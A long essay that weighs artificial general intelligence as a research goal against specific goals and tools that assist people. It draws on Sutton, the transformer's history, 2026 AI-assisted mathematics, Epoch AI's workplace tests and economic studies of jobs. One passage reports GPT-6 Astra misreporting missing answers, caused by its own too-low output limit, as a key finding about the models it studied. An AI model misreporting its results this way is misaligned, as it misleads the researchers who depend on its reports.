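Rich Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computing power "are ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin", because computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers usually plan as if they will always have the computers they have now, which would leave building in what people know about the problem as the only way to improve a program. This is satisfying and helps at first, but it eventually stops helping, and a simpler method running on a much bigger computer overtakes the program.

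He gave these examples:

- **Chess:** Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use people's understanding of the game. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions on special hardware. The losing researchers, Sutton wrote, "were not good losers" and complained that brute force was not how people played.
- **Go:** The same thing happened about 20 years later. Researchers had put great effort into avoiding search, and the programs that succeeded combined search with learning from games they played against themselves.
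- **Speech:** In the Defense Department's programme of the 1970s, some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and estimate from data how likely each state is to produce each sound. The statistical approach won and gradually took over the study of language by computer, and deep learning later took it further.

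Cheaper computing alone would not have been enough for chess. Because of the combinatorial explosion, a computer that doubles in speed every two years gains only about one extra move of look-ahead in a decade. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play a competent opponent would never allow, can cut the effective number of moves in each position from 35 to its square root, about six, so the same decade adds two extra moves. The technique fits Sutton's lesson because it works for many two-player games, but people still had to think of it.

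The speech case is also less clear-cut than Sutton suggested. Harpy, which met the agency's targets in 1976, borrowed from an earlier program based on hidden Markov models, but it also used a grammar and pronunciations that people had written. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in 2019 that computer vision still relied on human ingenuity too. People designed networks to use convolution, which lets them recognise a cat anywhere in a picture without learning each position separately. Sutton mentioned convolution, but counted it as part of the general method.

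A larger problem with citing the essay in favour of AGI is that a general method need not produce a general machine. Deep Blue used a method that works for many games but could play only chess, and Adams and colleagues named it as a classic example of the narrow AI they wanted the field to move beyond. The other programs in Sutton's examples were specialised too. His evidence therefore supports using general methods to build a better speech recogniser as much as it supports using them to build AGI.

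The essay is still relevant to choosing research goals. Sutton observed that the extra computing power arrives "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project". If a funder judges a three-year project by how well it solves a present problem, the researcher has good reason to build in expert knowledge, even when the result will soon be obsolete. A distant goal makes it easier to justify a method that performs worse than its rivals this year, although a funder could get the same advantage by allowing more time for a practical project, such as building a better mammogram reader.

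The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asked what range of problems Sutton's lesson applies to. Sutton's examples suggest that it applies at least where a computer can make millions of attempts and easily check which were good. A game has a winner, and a speech recogniser's output can be compared with a transcript. Designing a school curriculum has no comparable score, and because Sutton chose his examples from among the successes, we can't tell from them how far the lesson extends to problems like this.

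### Intelligence as a subject for science

Some researchers would want to build a general machine even if it had no commercial use. In 2006, Pei Wang argued in *Artificial Intelligence* that the field should study general-purpose systems that adapt to their environment and cope with too little knowledge and too few resources. AI would then join cognitive science in studying thought in people, machines and anything else that thinks. Researchers may learn little about thought from an excellent program for scheduling aircraft maintenance, because its designers have done most of the thinking. Nilsson expected scientific curiosity, as well as money, to sustain the goal, because people who want to understand the brain would keep building working models of what it does.

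This argument is hard to reconcile with Sutton's. He called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advised researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them and to build in only the methods by which a machine can discover things. If he is right, researchers who build a successful general machine may come to understand a good deal about learning but rather little about the thoughts that result. Large language models have largely followed this pattern. Researchers know exactly how they trained the models but have only a partial account of how the trained models do arithmetic or write a sonnet.

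Science can follow engineering, however. Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot, reasoning about them in 1824, worked out what limits the efficiency of any heat engine. Language models similarly give researchers something to study that nobody had in 2005, and researchers can read and change every number inside them. This is a reasonable argument for having such machines, but a weaker one for making them the aim of most researchers, since a few laboratories can build the models while many others study them, and some questions about learning are easier to answer with a small network.

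### Machines that do research

The largest promised benefit is faster discovery. The mathematician Jack Schwartz, often a critic of AI, wrote in 1987 that if artificial intelligences were possible at all, superintelligent ones might soon explore mathematics, science and engineering "at a rate far exceeding human ability", as Nilsson quotes him. I. J. Good went further in 1965, calling the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Specialised systems can speed up research too, but somebody has to build one for each kind of problem, while a general system could move between them.

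Until recently this was speculation, but in 2026 some evidence came from mathematics. On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on more than 370 problems. Retraction Watch reported that month, in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, that the company had withdrawn three of them because of a sign error. In *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven, a far higher rate than anyone would expect from a person given a list of open problems.

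On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a standard estimate. In August, someone at Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at it. The attempt failed but produced an improved result on a related problem, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

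The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Volunteers recompiled it, confirmed with two independent tools that it proves the right statement, and ran it through several separately written checkers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. This is close to what Nilsson meant by a habile system. Claude is a general-purpose model, and specialised software that only checks proofs made its work trustworthy.

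Alpöge took an active part in the work. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes how he started the search in an easier setting and then moved it to another, where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof has not yet given mathematicians much understanding. There is no human-readable paper, and Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). People now have years of work ahead to find out why the machine's discovery is true.

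These results strongly support the view that AI can speed up research, at least in mathematics. They are weaker evidence about research in general, because mathematics has the kind of easy, reliable scoring that helped in chess and speech. Three days before Alpöge's announcement, the research group Epoch AI published a test on work that is harder to score. It gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026), who described the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that no model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings.

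One such failure occurred in an earlier round, when GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models under study could produce in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, noted that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that called for judgment. They warned that a score of 65% still means a failed task, because a person has to find and fix the mistakes.

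The finding that no model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task is less bad than it sounds. Epoch had removed a basic charting task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try and staff had already partly automated that step. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, the remaining ones will always make the models look bad. Two Claude models also analysed a data centre as well as Epoch expects a contractor to, which is below its standard for employees but is work people are paid to do. The test also covers only one small organisation's work, much of it research.

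By Nilsson's measure, the models of late 2026 are well short of human-level AI, even though one of them helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defined as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He acknowledged that this leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many. AI cannot yet replace a roofer's helper, and probably cannot replace a marriage counsellor either. This may not matter much to someone who wants AGI because it would speed up research, since a machine can be very valuable to science without being able to wash dishes. But that is also a reason to doubt that science needs the full range of human abilities.

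### Did the goal produce the machines?

Even if general-purpose models are as valuable as their makers think, researchers might not have needed to aim at them. The history of the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, gives some support to both sides.

The attention mechanism began in machine translation. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio were working on translation networks that had to encode the whole source sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers, and did badly on long sentences. They added attention, which lets the network weight each source word by its relevance to the next word of the translation. But the network still had to finish processing each word before starting the next.

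In June 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, nearly all at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*. Their network used attention throughout instead of reading word by word. In "she put the bank statement in a drawer", it can give "statement" a high weight when computing the meaning of "bank", and it does this for every word at once. Graphics chips can do many small calculations simultaneously, so training became much faster. The team's larger model trained for three and a half days on eight chips and beat the previous best English-to-German result by more than two points on BLEU, a score that measures overlap with human translations.

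In June 2018 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a transformer to predict the next word in thousands of unpublished books, then trained it a little more for each of twelve language tasks. It set records on nine of them. The following year they trained a larger version, GPT-2, on text from millions of web pages, and found that it could attempt tasks such as summarising and translating without extra training for them.

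In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's prediction error, or loss, fell in proportion to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), as long as data and computing power did not run short. Ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 16%. The gain was modest, but it was so regular that OpenAI could estimate the benefit of a much larger model before paying to train it. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, followed within months, and ChatGPT in 2022. From 2024 OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, rewarding them when they reached correct answers. This made them much better at mathematics.

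Supporters of near-term practical methods can fairly cite the first half of this history as evidence for their view. Translation gave researchers plenty of data, a clear score and an employer with a reason to pay, and the transformer came out of an effort to improve that score. Neither the transformer nor the chips, which had been developed for video games, required anyone to agree on what intelligence was.

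Even so, a practical problem can attract people with broader ambitions, as translation did at Google. The team also tried the transformer on grammatical parsing and planned to extend it to images, audio and video. In the same month, seven of its eight members published *One Model To Learn Them All*, about a single network they had trained on translation, speech recognition and image tasks together.

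OpenAI's role is better evidence for the general aim. Google invented the transformer and by 2019 was using one to interpret search queries, a sensible use for a search company. It is harder to see why a company with a specific product in mind would have spent millions of dollars on GPT-3, which was not designed for a particular task. The aim also helped OpenAI raise the money. When Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, the two companies said the partnership was meant to build AGI.

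But Google was scaling up language models too. In 2019, before GPT-3, its researchers trained T5, a transformer with 11 billion parameters that treated every language task as turning one text into another. Companies trying to build useful products might have developed general-purpose models anyway, perhaps a few years later, though we can't know how long the delay would have been.

The general aim was also a poor guide to which method would work. DeepMind had it from the start and put much of its early effort into games, while OpenAI spent years on a video-game team and a robot hand. The 2012 roadmap is a clearer case, because its twelve contributors had no products to distract them. Adams and colleagues proposed to follow human development from birth to adulthood, drawing on the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky, and believed the lack of a common framework was the greatest obstacle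 to progress. The successful laboratories had no such framework and did not follow the stages of human development. Users can give their models new tasks without reprogramming them, which satisfies the roadmap's first requirement fairly well. The models satisfy another requirement, continual learning from experience, much less well, because their parameters normally stay fixed after training.

Nilsson also thought it important, and perhaps necessary, to work towards a list of abilities that Brooks had suggested, starting with a two-year-old's ability to recognise objects and including a six-year-old's manual dexterity. Machines helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis while many robots still handled objects more clumsily than a six-year-old. Nilsson was more prescient about "learning by reading", in which researchers wanted programs to gather knowledge from books and the web, roughly as language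 models do. The leading program of the time, TextRunner, turned sentences into logical facts, such as who founded eBay. Language models learned far more from text by predicting the next word, without anyone specifying what form a fact should take.

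## The case for specific goals and for tools that assist people

The aim of general intelligence led capable researchers to work on video games, robot hands and the stages of childhood before any of them built a large language model. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that it has done further harm, because such a vague goal makes for bad science and lets a few companies decide what the field is for. Other critics, who began writing long before the term "AGI" existed, wanted machines that help people think rather than think for them. The arguments for specific goals and for tools that assist people fit together, because a researcher who sets out to help radiologists has to find out what radiologists need.

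### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use "trap" to mean something that stops researchers from choosing good goals. They describe six traps, all existing problems in AI research, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

The *illusion of consensus* arises when people who use the same word assume they share a goal. An investor may take "AGI" to mean software that earns money without staff, while a psychologist takes it to mean a machine that learns as a child does, and both can applaud the same speech about it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield's remark that "nobody really knows exactly what an AGI would look like". Constant use makes the term feel familiar, so fewer people ask what it refers to. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to disagreement itself. Researchers who study privacy or fairness also disagree about what those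 words mean, but they know this and argue about it openly.

They call the next trap *supercharging bad science*, meaning that vague concepts and loose experiments make unreliable research even less reliable. In 2022 Nanyi Fei and colleagues presented a model as a step towards AGI in the title of their paper. They took its ability to link particular objects with a wider visual scene as evidence of imagination, without showing that this resembles human imagination. A prediction of progress towards AGI is hard to disprove because researchers can count almost any improvement as success, whereas a prediction that a program will find 90% of tumours can turn out to be wrong. A vague goal also makes it easier for researchers to try many things, keep whatever worked and present it as their original hypothesis.

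Researchers are *presuming value-neutrality* when they treat a choice that depends on values as purely technical. An example is "universal intelligence", which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined in 2007 as the reward an agent can collect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Defining intelligence, like defining health, requires deciding which abilities are worth having, even when the definition looks purely mathematical. Someone who adopts a definition of AGI makes that decision too, often without noticing.

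In a *goal lottery*, a field adopts a goal because of luck or money rather than merit. For example, OpenAI's economic definition of AGI suits investors but leaves out much that scientists and the public care about. Researchers also chase top scores on popular benchmarks because high scores bring attention and funding, even when they are poor indicators of how a model performs in real use. Similarly, deep learning was long neglected while industry spent heavily on expert systems. This last example complicates the argument for specific goals, because expert systems were specialised, and it shows that practical goals can also be adopted without merit.

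*Generality debt* builds up when developers put off deciding what a system is for because it can supposedly do anything. The name comes from "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that somebody has to fix later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a model can do and its performance on data it has not seen before, and complain that most papers don't specify which meaning they use. They also cite the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who argued in 2024 that a truly general system is hard to test. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions. They can test a mammogram reader, for example, on scans from the kinds of machines and patients it will be used with. A "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment" has no standard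 operating conditions, so nobody can say when testing is complete.

Users can partly get around this. A hospital can test whether a general-purpose model writes accurate discharge letters without testing how well it plays chess, just as Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. But then every hospital has to do testing that the maker of a specialised product would have done once.

The last trap is *normalized exclusion*, in which the people who will live with a technology, and experts from other fields, have no say in its goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that OpenAI would achieve AGI only once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits, which meant that two companies had privately set the milestone for a machine meant to serve everybody. Journalists also tend to repeat claims that AI can replace the experts in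 a field without asking any of those experts, and the cost of computing power keeps most universities out. Another of their examples, unrelated to AGI, is Google's photo software, which labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015. More than eight years later, large companies still had no proper solution.

### Would a better definition be enough?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically, that the field pursue many goals by many routes, and that more communities and disciplines help choose the goals. They also want to spread computing power more evenly among approaches, which would affect budgets. They accept that a single shared goal is sometimes necessary, as it may be in dealing with climate change, but they don't think a field should assume from the start that it needs one.

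Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also respond to people who accept these criticisms but propose to fix the definition of AGI. Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in 2023, with a scale of levels of AGI modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues praise the attempt and concede that they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids the traps. They still reject AGI as a goal, for three reasons. People usually want it as a goal because it offers the field one unifying vision, which conflicts with pluralism. The words "general" and "intelligence" raise such high expectations that they will encourage hype however carefully anyone defines them. And people who concentrate on a technology lose sight of those it should serve, which is why the paper's fallback goal is to benefit human beings.

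That replacement is at least as vague as AGI. Mark Zuckerberg could endorse it without changing any of Meta's plans. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues partly answer this objection by saying that researchers already have good methods for checking whether a product meets the needs of patients or students, and that the public can debate the rest democratically. But this answer works because "patients" and "students" are specific. It therefore depends on their first recommendation, and the grand goal adds little to it.

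Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue from examples and don't compare research that aims at AGI with research that doesn't, so they don't show how much of the damage comes from the goal itself. Evidence from medicine suggests that specific goals don't prevent bad science. In 2021 Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed machine-learning programs for detecting Covid-19 or predicting its course from chest scans, a specific and urgent goal. From 2,212 papers they selected 62 that reported their methods well enough to assess, and judged none fit for clinical use because of flawed methods or biased data. Conversely, OpenAI's researchers had the vague goal of AGI and still produced precise, refutable science when they measured how a model's error falls as the model grows.

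Hype about AI would also continue if researchers stopped aiming at general intelligence. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha thinks such language misdirects public concern about AI. A decision by university researchers to pursue other goals would probably not have changed the speech.

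The illusion of consensus and generality debt do seem to come largely from the goal of AGI, since both depend on a term that can mean almost anything. Benchmark chasing, careless experiments and exclusion come more from the rewards that journals, investors and employers offer, and they are common among people who have never mentioned AGI. So the recommendation to be specific is sound, but it doesn't require anyone to give up AGI as a long-term hope. A laboratory with that hope can still state exactly which results from its next experiment would show that its idea is wrong.

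### Turing's test and the comparison with flight

The best-known earlier attack was on the Turing test, a more specific target. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes and Ford (1995) treated the test as an experiment and found it badly designed. Psychology students learn early never to design an experiment that succeeds by detecting nothing. A machine passes Turing's test when the judge detects no difference between it and a person, which may mean the machine is intelligent or the judge asked poor questions. The test also can't measure partial progress, because a machine that seems human in 90% of what it writes will still usually fail.

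Hayes and Ford also worried about what the Turing test rewards. One winner of the Loebner competition, an annual contest for chatbots, deliberately mistyped words and then corrected them at human speed. A machine that competes this way has to hide any talent that people lack, so they concluded that researchers would end up building "an artificial con artist". A 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen supports their prediction. Judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and a language model at once. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular humanlike character, and 36% of the time when they had not, although the model was equally intelligent in both cases.

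Hayes and Ford's more famous comparison is with flight. For centuries inventors had only birds as an example of heavy flying creatures, so they sensibly copied the feathers, the flapping wings and sometimes even the beak. According to Hayes and Ford, engineers made rapid progress only after they replaced imitation with functional goals. The Wright brothers separated the problems of power-to-weight ratio, lift and stability and solved them one at a time. Experiments with artificial wings revealed the principle of the aerofoil. People could recognise an aerofoil in a gull's wing only after that, because the wing is too complicated to have suggested the idea. No one considers aviation a failure because aeroplanes, which now fly at three times the speed of sound, can't land on a branch.

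The comparison with the Wright brothers is a good argument against imitation but a much weaker one against AGI. The Wrights had a single distant goal, controlled, powered flight, and it helped them choose which smaller problems to work on. The real difference from AGI is that they could easily tell whether they had reached their goal. They also studied birds. Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 that he had watched buzzards keep their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers built a wing that twisted.

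Language models have since acquired their abilities by imitating human writing, the sort of approach Hayes and Ford advised against. People now talk to these programs every day, though Hayes and Ford wrote that human conversation might always be beyond computers and that "a truly human-like program would be nearly useless." But Hayes and Ford were right that much of the programs' value comes from abilities people lack, such as reading a 300-page contract in seconds.

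Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, objects that Hayes and Ford misread Turing. On this account, the test was a thought experiment, and Turing chose conversation as a concession to critics who had dismissed chess as too bound by rules. Turing also considered it cheating to build a machine specifically to pass the test. Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy never planned to run the test, and used it as a loose definition of their subject. If so, the test did less harm to serious AI research than Hayes and Ford feared, although it led to an annual contest that Minsky called "obnoxious and unproductive".

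### Machines as partners

Hayes and Ford wanted superhuman tools that would amplify people's thinking the way hydraulic machinery amplifies their muscles. French (2012), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, likewise proposed that computers should interact with people rather than imitate them, an idea that was already decades old.

In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of how he spent his thinking time. He spent about 85% of it preparing to think. He took hours to plot graphs that he then understood at a glance, and hours more to convert six experimenters' measurements into a common form so that he could compare them in a few seconds. He admitted that he had often chosen problems because the clerical work looked manageable.

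*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers would calculate, plot, search and simulate. Licklider compared it to the partnership between the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, which cannot reproduce without each other. Computers of the time could solve a problem only after somebody had fully specified it. Licklider wanted them to help people find the right question, so they had to respond quickly enough to keep up with a conversation.

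Licklider conceded that machines alone might do most thinking in the distant future, but he defended symbiosis between people and computers as the best arrangement until then. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". In 1962 he took charge of computing research at the Advanced Research Projects Agency, where he funded both interactive computing and AI laboratories.

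One of the people he funded was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined his aim as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He counted language, working methods and training among the means, along with physical tools, because a new tool is of little use to someone who keeps working in the old way. His main illustration is an imaginary architect who designs a building on a screen with help from a computer "clerk". The clerk calculates that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and shows where the building's occupants will get in each other's way.

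Engelbart recommended starting with whatever would bring the quickest gains and using those gains to speed up the next round of research. He chose computer programming as the first task. By 1968 his group could demonstrate a mouse, linked documents and two people editing the same page from different places. This is one of the best records of any research programme in computing, and the work did not require agreement on what intelligence is.

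In his 2018 essay "Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet", Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished imitating people from two other goals. One was intelligence augmentation, such as a search engine. The other was what he called intelligent infrastructure, meaning networks of data, computers and physical things that make life safer or easier. The essay opens with an ultrasound scan during his partner's pregnancy, which showed white spots around the baby's heart. A geneticist put the risk of Down syndrome at one in 20, but the test that would settle the question had about a one in 300 chance of killing the baby. Jordan found that the statistics linking the spots to Down syndrome came from a British study done a decade earlier with a lower-resolution scanner, and he suspected that the newer machine was picking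 up noise. The couple declined the test, and the baby was healthy.

The clinic lacked a system that kept track of where the statistics came from and whether they still applied to the equipment in use. A more intelligent machine might still have missed the problem. Jordan argued that imitating people is neither necessary nor sufficient for building such systems. The Computing Community Consortium (2018), an organisation of American computing researchers, drew attention that May to his view that universities have an essential role in this work, even if industry drives most of the development. Large language models have made Jordan's distinction less sharp, since one model can now serve as a search tool, process the old study and prompt staff to check the scanner. Somebody still has to connect the model to the hospital's records and make sure that it gives that prompt.

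### The Turing Trap

Engelbart and Licklider mostly argued that assistance would work better. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson added that it would also leave people with more power. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) centers on the distinction between substitutes, which do a person's work, and complements, which make that work more valuable.

Suppose a paralegal's work is worth $100,000 a year to a law firm. If a machine can do the same work for $20,000, the firm has no reason to pay the paralegal more than $20,000. Suppose instead the $20,000 machine is useless on its own but raises the value of the paralegal's work to $160,000. The firm could then pay the paralegal up to $140,000 and still break even, and it would lose a lot if the paralegal left. Actual pay may be much lower, because other people can learn to use the machine, but the paralegal has some bargaining power.

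Brynjolfsson extends this argument from wages to politics. Much of the knowledge that businesses need has always been in their employees' heads, where nobody else can own it, and this has spread power among many people. A company that puts that knowledge into a machine can own, copy and sell it. A government could still tax the owners and share out the proceeds, but if the owners later stopped sharing, people whom the economy no longer needs would have little power to object, which is why he calls the situation a "trap".

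He also argues that replacing people creates less wealth in the long run. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece 3,500 years ago, the Greeks would have had limitless clay pots, free cart repairs and automated bloodletting, but no vaccines or telephones. Most economic value since then has come from new goods and services, and about 60% of workers today are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. This is a good objection to machines that can only copy what people already do, but it has less force against a general machine that can also invent things, which is what supporters of AGI say they want.

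Brynjolfsson argues that incentives lead people to concentrate on replacing workers, even though assisting them is valuable. A professor can ask a student to match a human skill, knowing that it must be possible because people do it. A manager can replace a worker with a machine without redesigning the business. Governments tax wages more heavily than capital. In the United States in 2021, the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. None of these incentives depends on whether researchers want AGI, so most of them would remain if researchers dropped that goal.

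### The evidence from jobs

In August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen tested part of the theory using payroll records for millions of American workers. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 13% since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected whole companies. Older workers in the same occupations had not seen the same decline. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate tasks, and did not appear in those where people mainly used it as an aid.

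This fits the Turing Trap fairly well, except that pay hardly changed, whereas a theory about bargaining power predicts that it should fall. Employers may find it easier to stop hiring than to cut wages, so pay could still fall later. The effect of AI is also hard to separate from the slump in technology hiring that began in 2022, when interest rates rose.

Other studies from 2025 found much smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI with official records, and found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than about 1%. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when earlier technologies arrived. These results are compatible with losses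 among young programmers, who are a small part of the workforce. All three studies also measured the effects of models far weaker than those of late 2026.

Gonçalves doubts that the distinction between automation and augmentation can support so much of the argument. A nineteenth-century knitting frame augmented its operator and put several other knitters out of work. Brynjolfsson's example of augmentation is Amazon, which reinvented the bookshop instead of just replacing cashiers with robots. Gonçalves asks how much bargaining power Amazon's subcontracted workers have.

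Simple arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose a tool makes each worker g times as productive and the price of the work falls to 1/g of what it was. Customers then buy g^ε times as much, where ε (the price elasticity of demand) measures how strongly they respond to price. The number of workers needed is therefore multiplied by g^ε/g, or g^(ε−1). If the tool doubles productivity, employment falls by 29% when ε is 0.5 and rises by 41% when ε is 1.5. Jet engines made pilots far more productive, and airlines hired more of them because cheaper flights attracted so many passengers. A tool's designers can't tell from the tool alone whether it will raise or lower employment.

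### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a broader defence of treating AI as a tool in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this does not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they are not predicting that AI will matter little. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and adopting those products. Each happens at its own pace, and they expect the largest economic effects to take decades. Meanwhile, they expect a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI.

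If they are right, users often need something other than a better model. A hospital may need evidence that a tool is reliable, staff who know how to use it and someone who is responsible when it fails. This gives researchers good reasons to work on specific uses even if general-purpose models keep improving. Narayanan's group studies how to evaluate AI agents for qualities beyond capability that matter in real use.

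By September the essay had become so influential that Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter after it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. By July 2026, when he addressed the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan had attached a more explicit condition to the position. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. He also acknowledged that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, and advised his audience to build skills that complement AI.

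The forum essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI belongs with past technologies. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people do, and do it better. If it can, theahura argues, there will be no jobs left, almost by definition. But people might keep some jobs because machines are scarce and are more valuable in other work, or because customers prefer a person, though those jobs might not pay well. Still, theahura has identified the central question, because AI, unlike electricity, might learn to supervise itself.

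### When the assistant is better than the person

A general-purpose model can be an excellent assistant. Engelbart's clerk had to handle survey data, building catalogues, sunlight and the daily routines of a building's occupants, which would have taken many separate programs in 1962. So people who want to assist architects may get more help from the products of AGI research than from a laboratory that has focused on architects for ten years. This weakens the case for giving up the general goal in order to help people, but someone still has to find out what architects want.

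The same model can also assist one person and replace another. An experienced programmer may use it to take on more ambitious projects, while a company uses it to avoid hiring graduates. Developers have some influence over which happens, because they can build a product that shows its reasoning and leaves decisions to the user, or one that finishes the job unattended. They can also test how well a person works with the system, whereas most benchmarks test the system alone.

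Such tests often give disappointing results. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better at the task than the machine, but when the machine was better, the person usually made the result worse, for example by overruling correct answers. Licklider expected symbiosis to last only until machines could think well by themselves, and for some tasks that period may already be over.

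Brynjolfsson admits in a footnote that telling complements to human labor from substitutes for it is "trickier in practice" than in theory, so he prefers fairer taxes and broad training to rules that require or forbid particular technologies. Under his proposal, researchers could keep building general machines, but companies would have less reason to use them to replace staff.

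## The case for strong specialised systems, tested against the record

Most people who want AI to assist workers have asked for fairly modest tools. Goldfeder and colleagues want machines that far exceed people, and think researchers will get them sooner by giving up on generality. They argue from the nature of human intelligence and from mathematics. They also make the testable prediction that a system devoted to one domain will outperform one that tries to cover everything. Researchers have compared the two kinds of system several times since 2023, and general-purpose models have won more often than this prediction would suggest.

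### Are people general?

LeCun objected to the term "AGI" well before the 2026 paper. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said his group at Meta preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence" because human intelligence is "quite specialized". He has since left Meta and founded a company with that name.

Goldfeder and colleagues identify two reasons why people call human intelligence general. An educated adult can do many different things, such as plan a journey, cross a crowded room and recognise a friend, and people can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They consider both reasons circular because both start from a list of things that people are good at. Evolution made people good at what kept their ancestors alive. Goldfeder and colleagues use this to explain Moravec's paradox, that walking is easy for people and hard for machines,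 while chess is the other way round. Because a program on an ordinary computer can easily beat Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player in history, they conclude that people are bad at chess and that Carlsen is much less bad than the rest.

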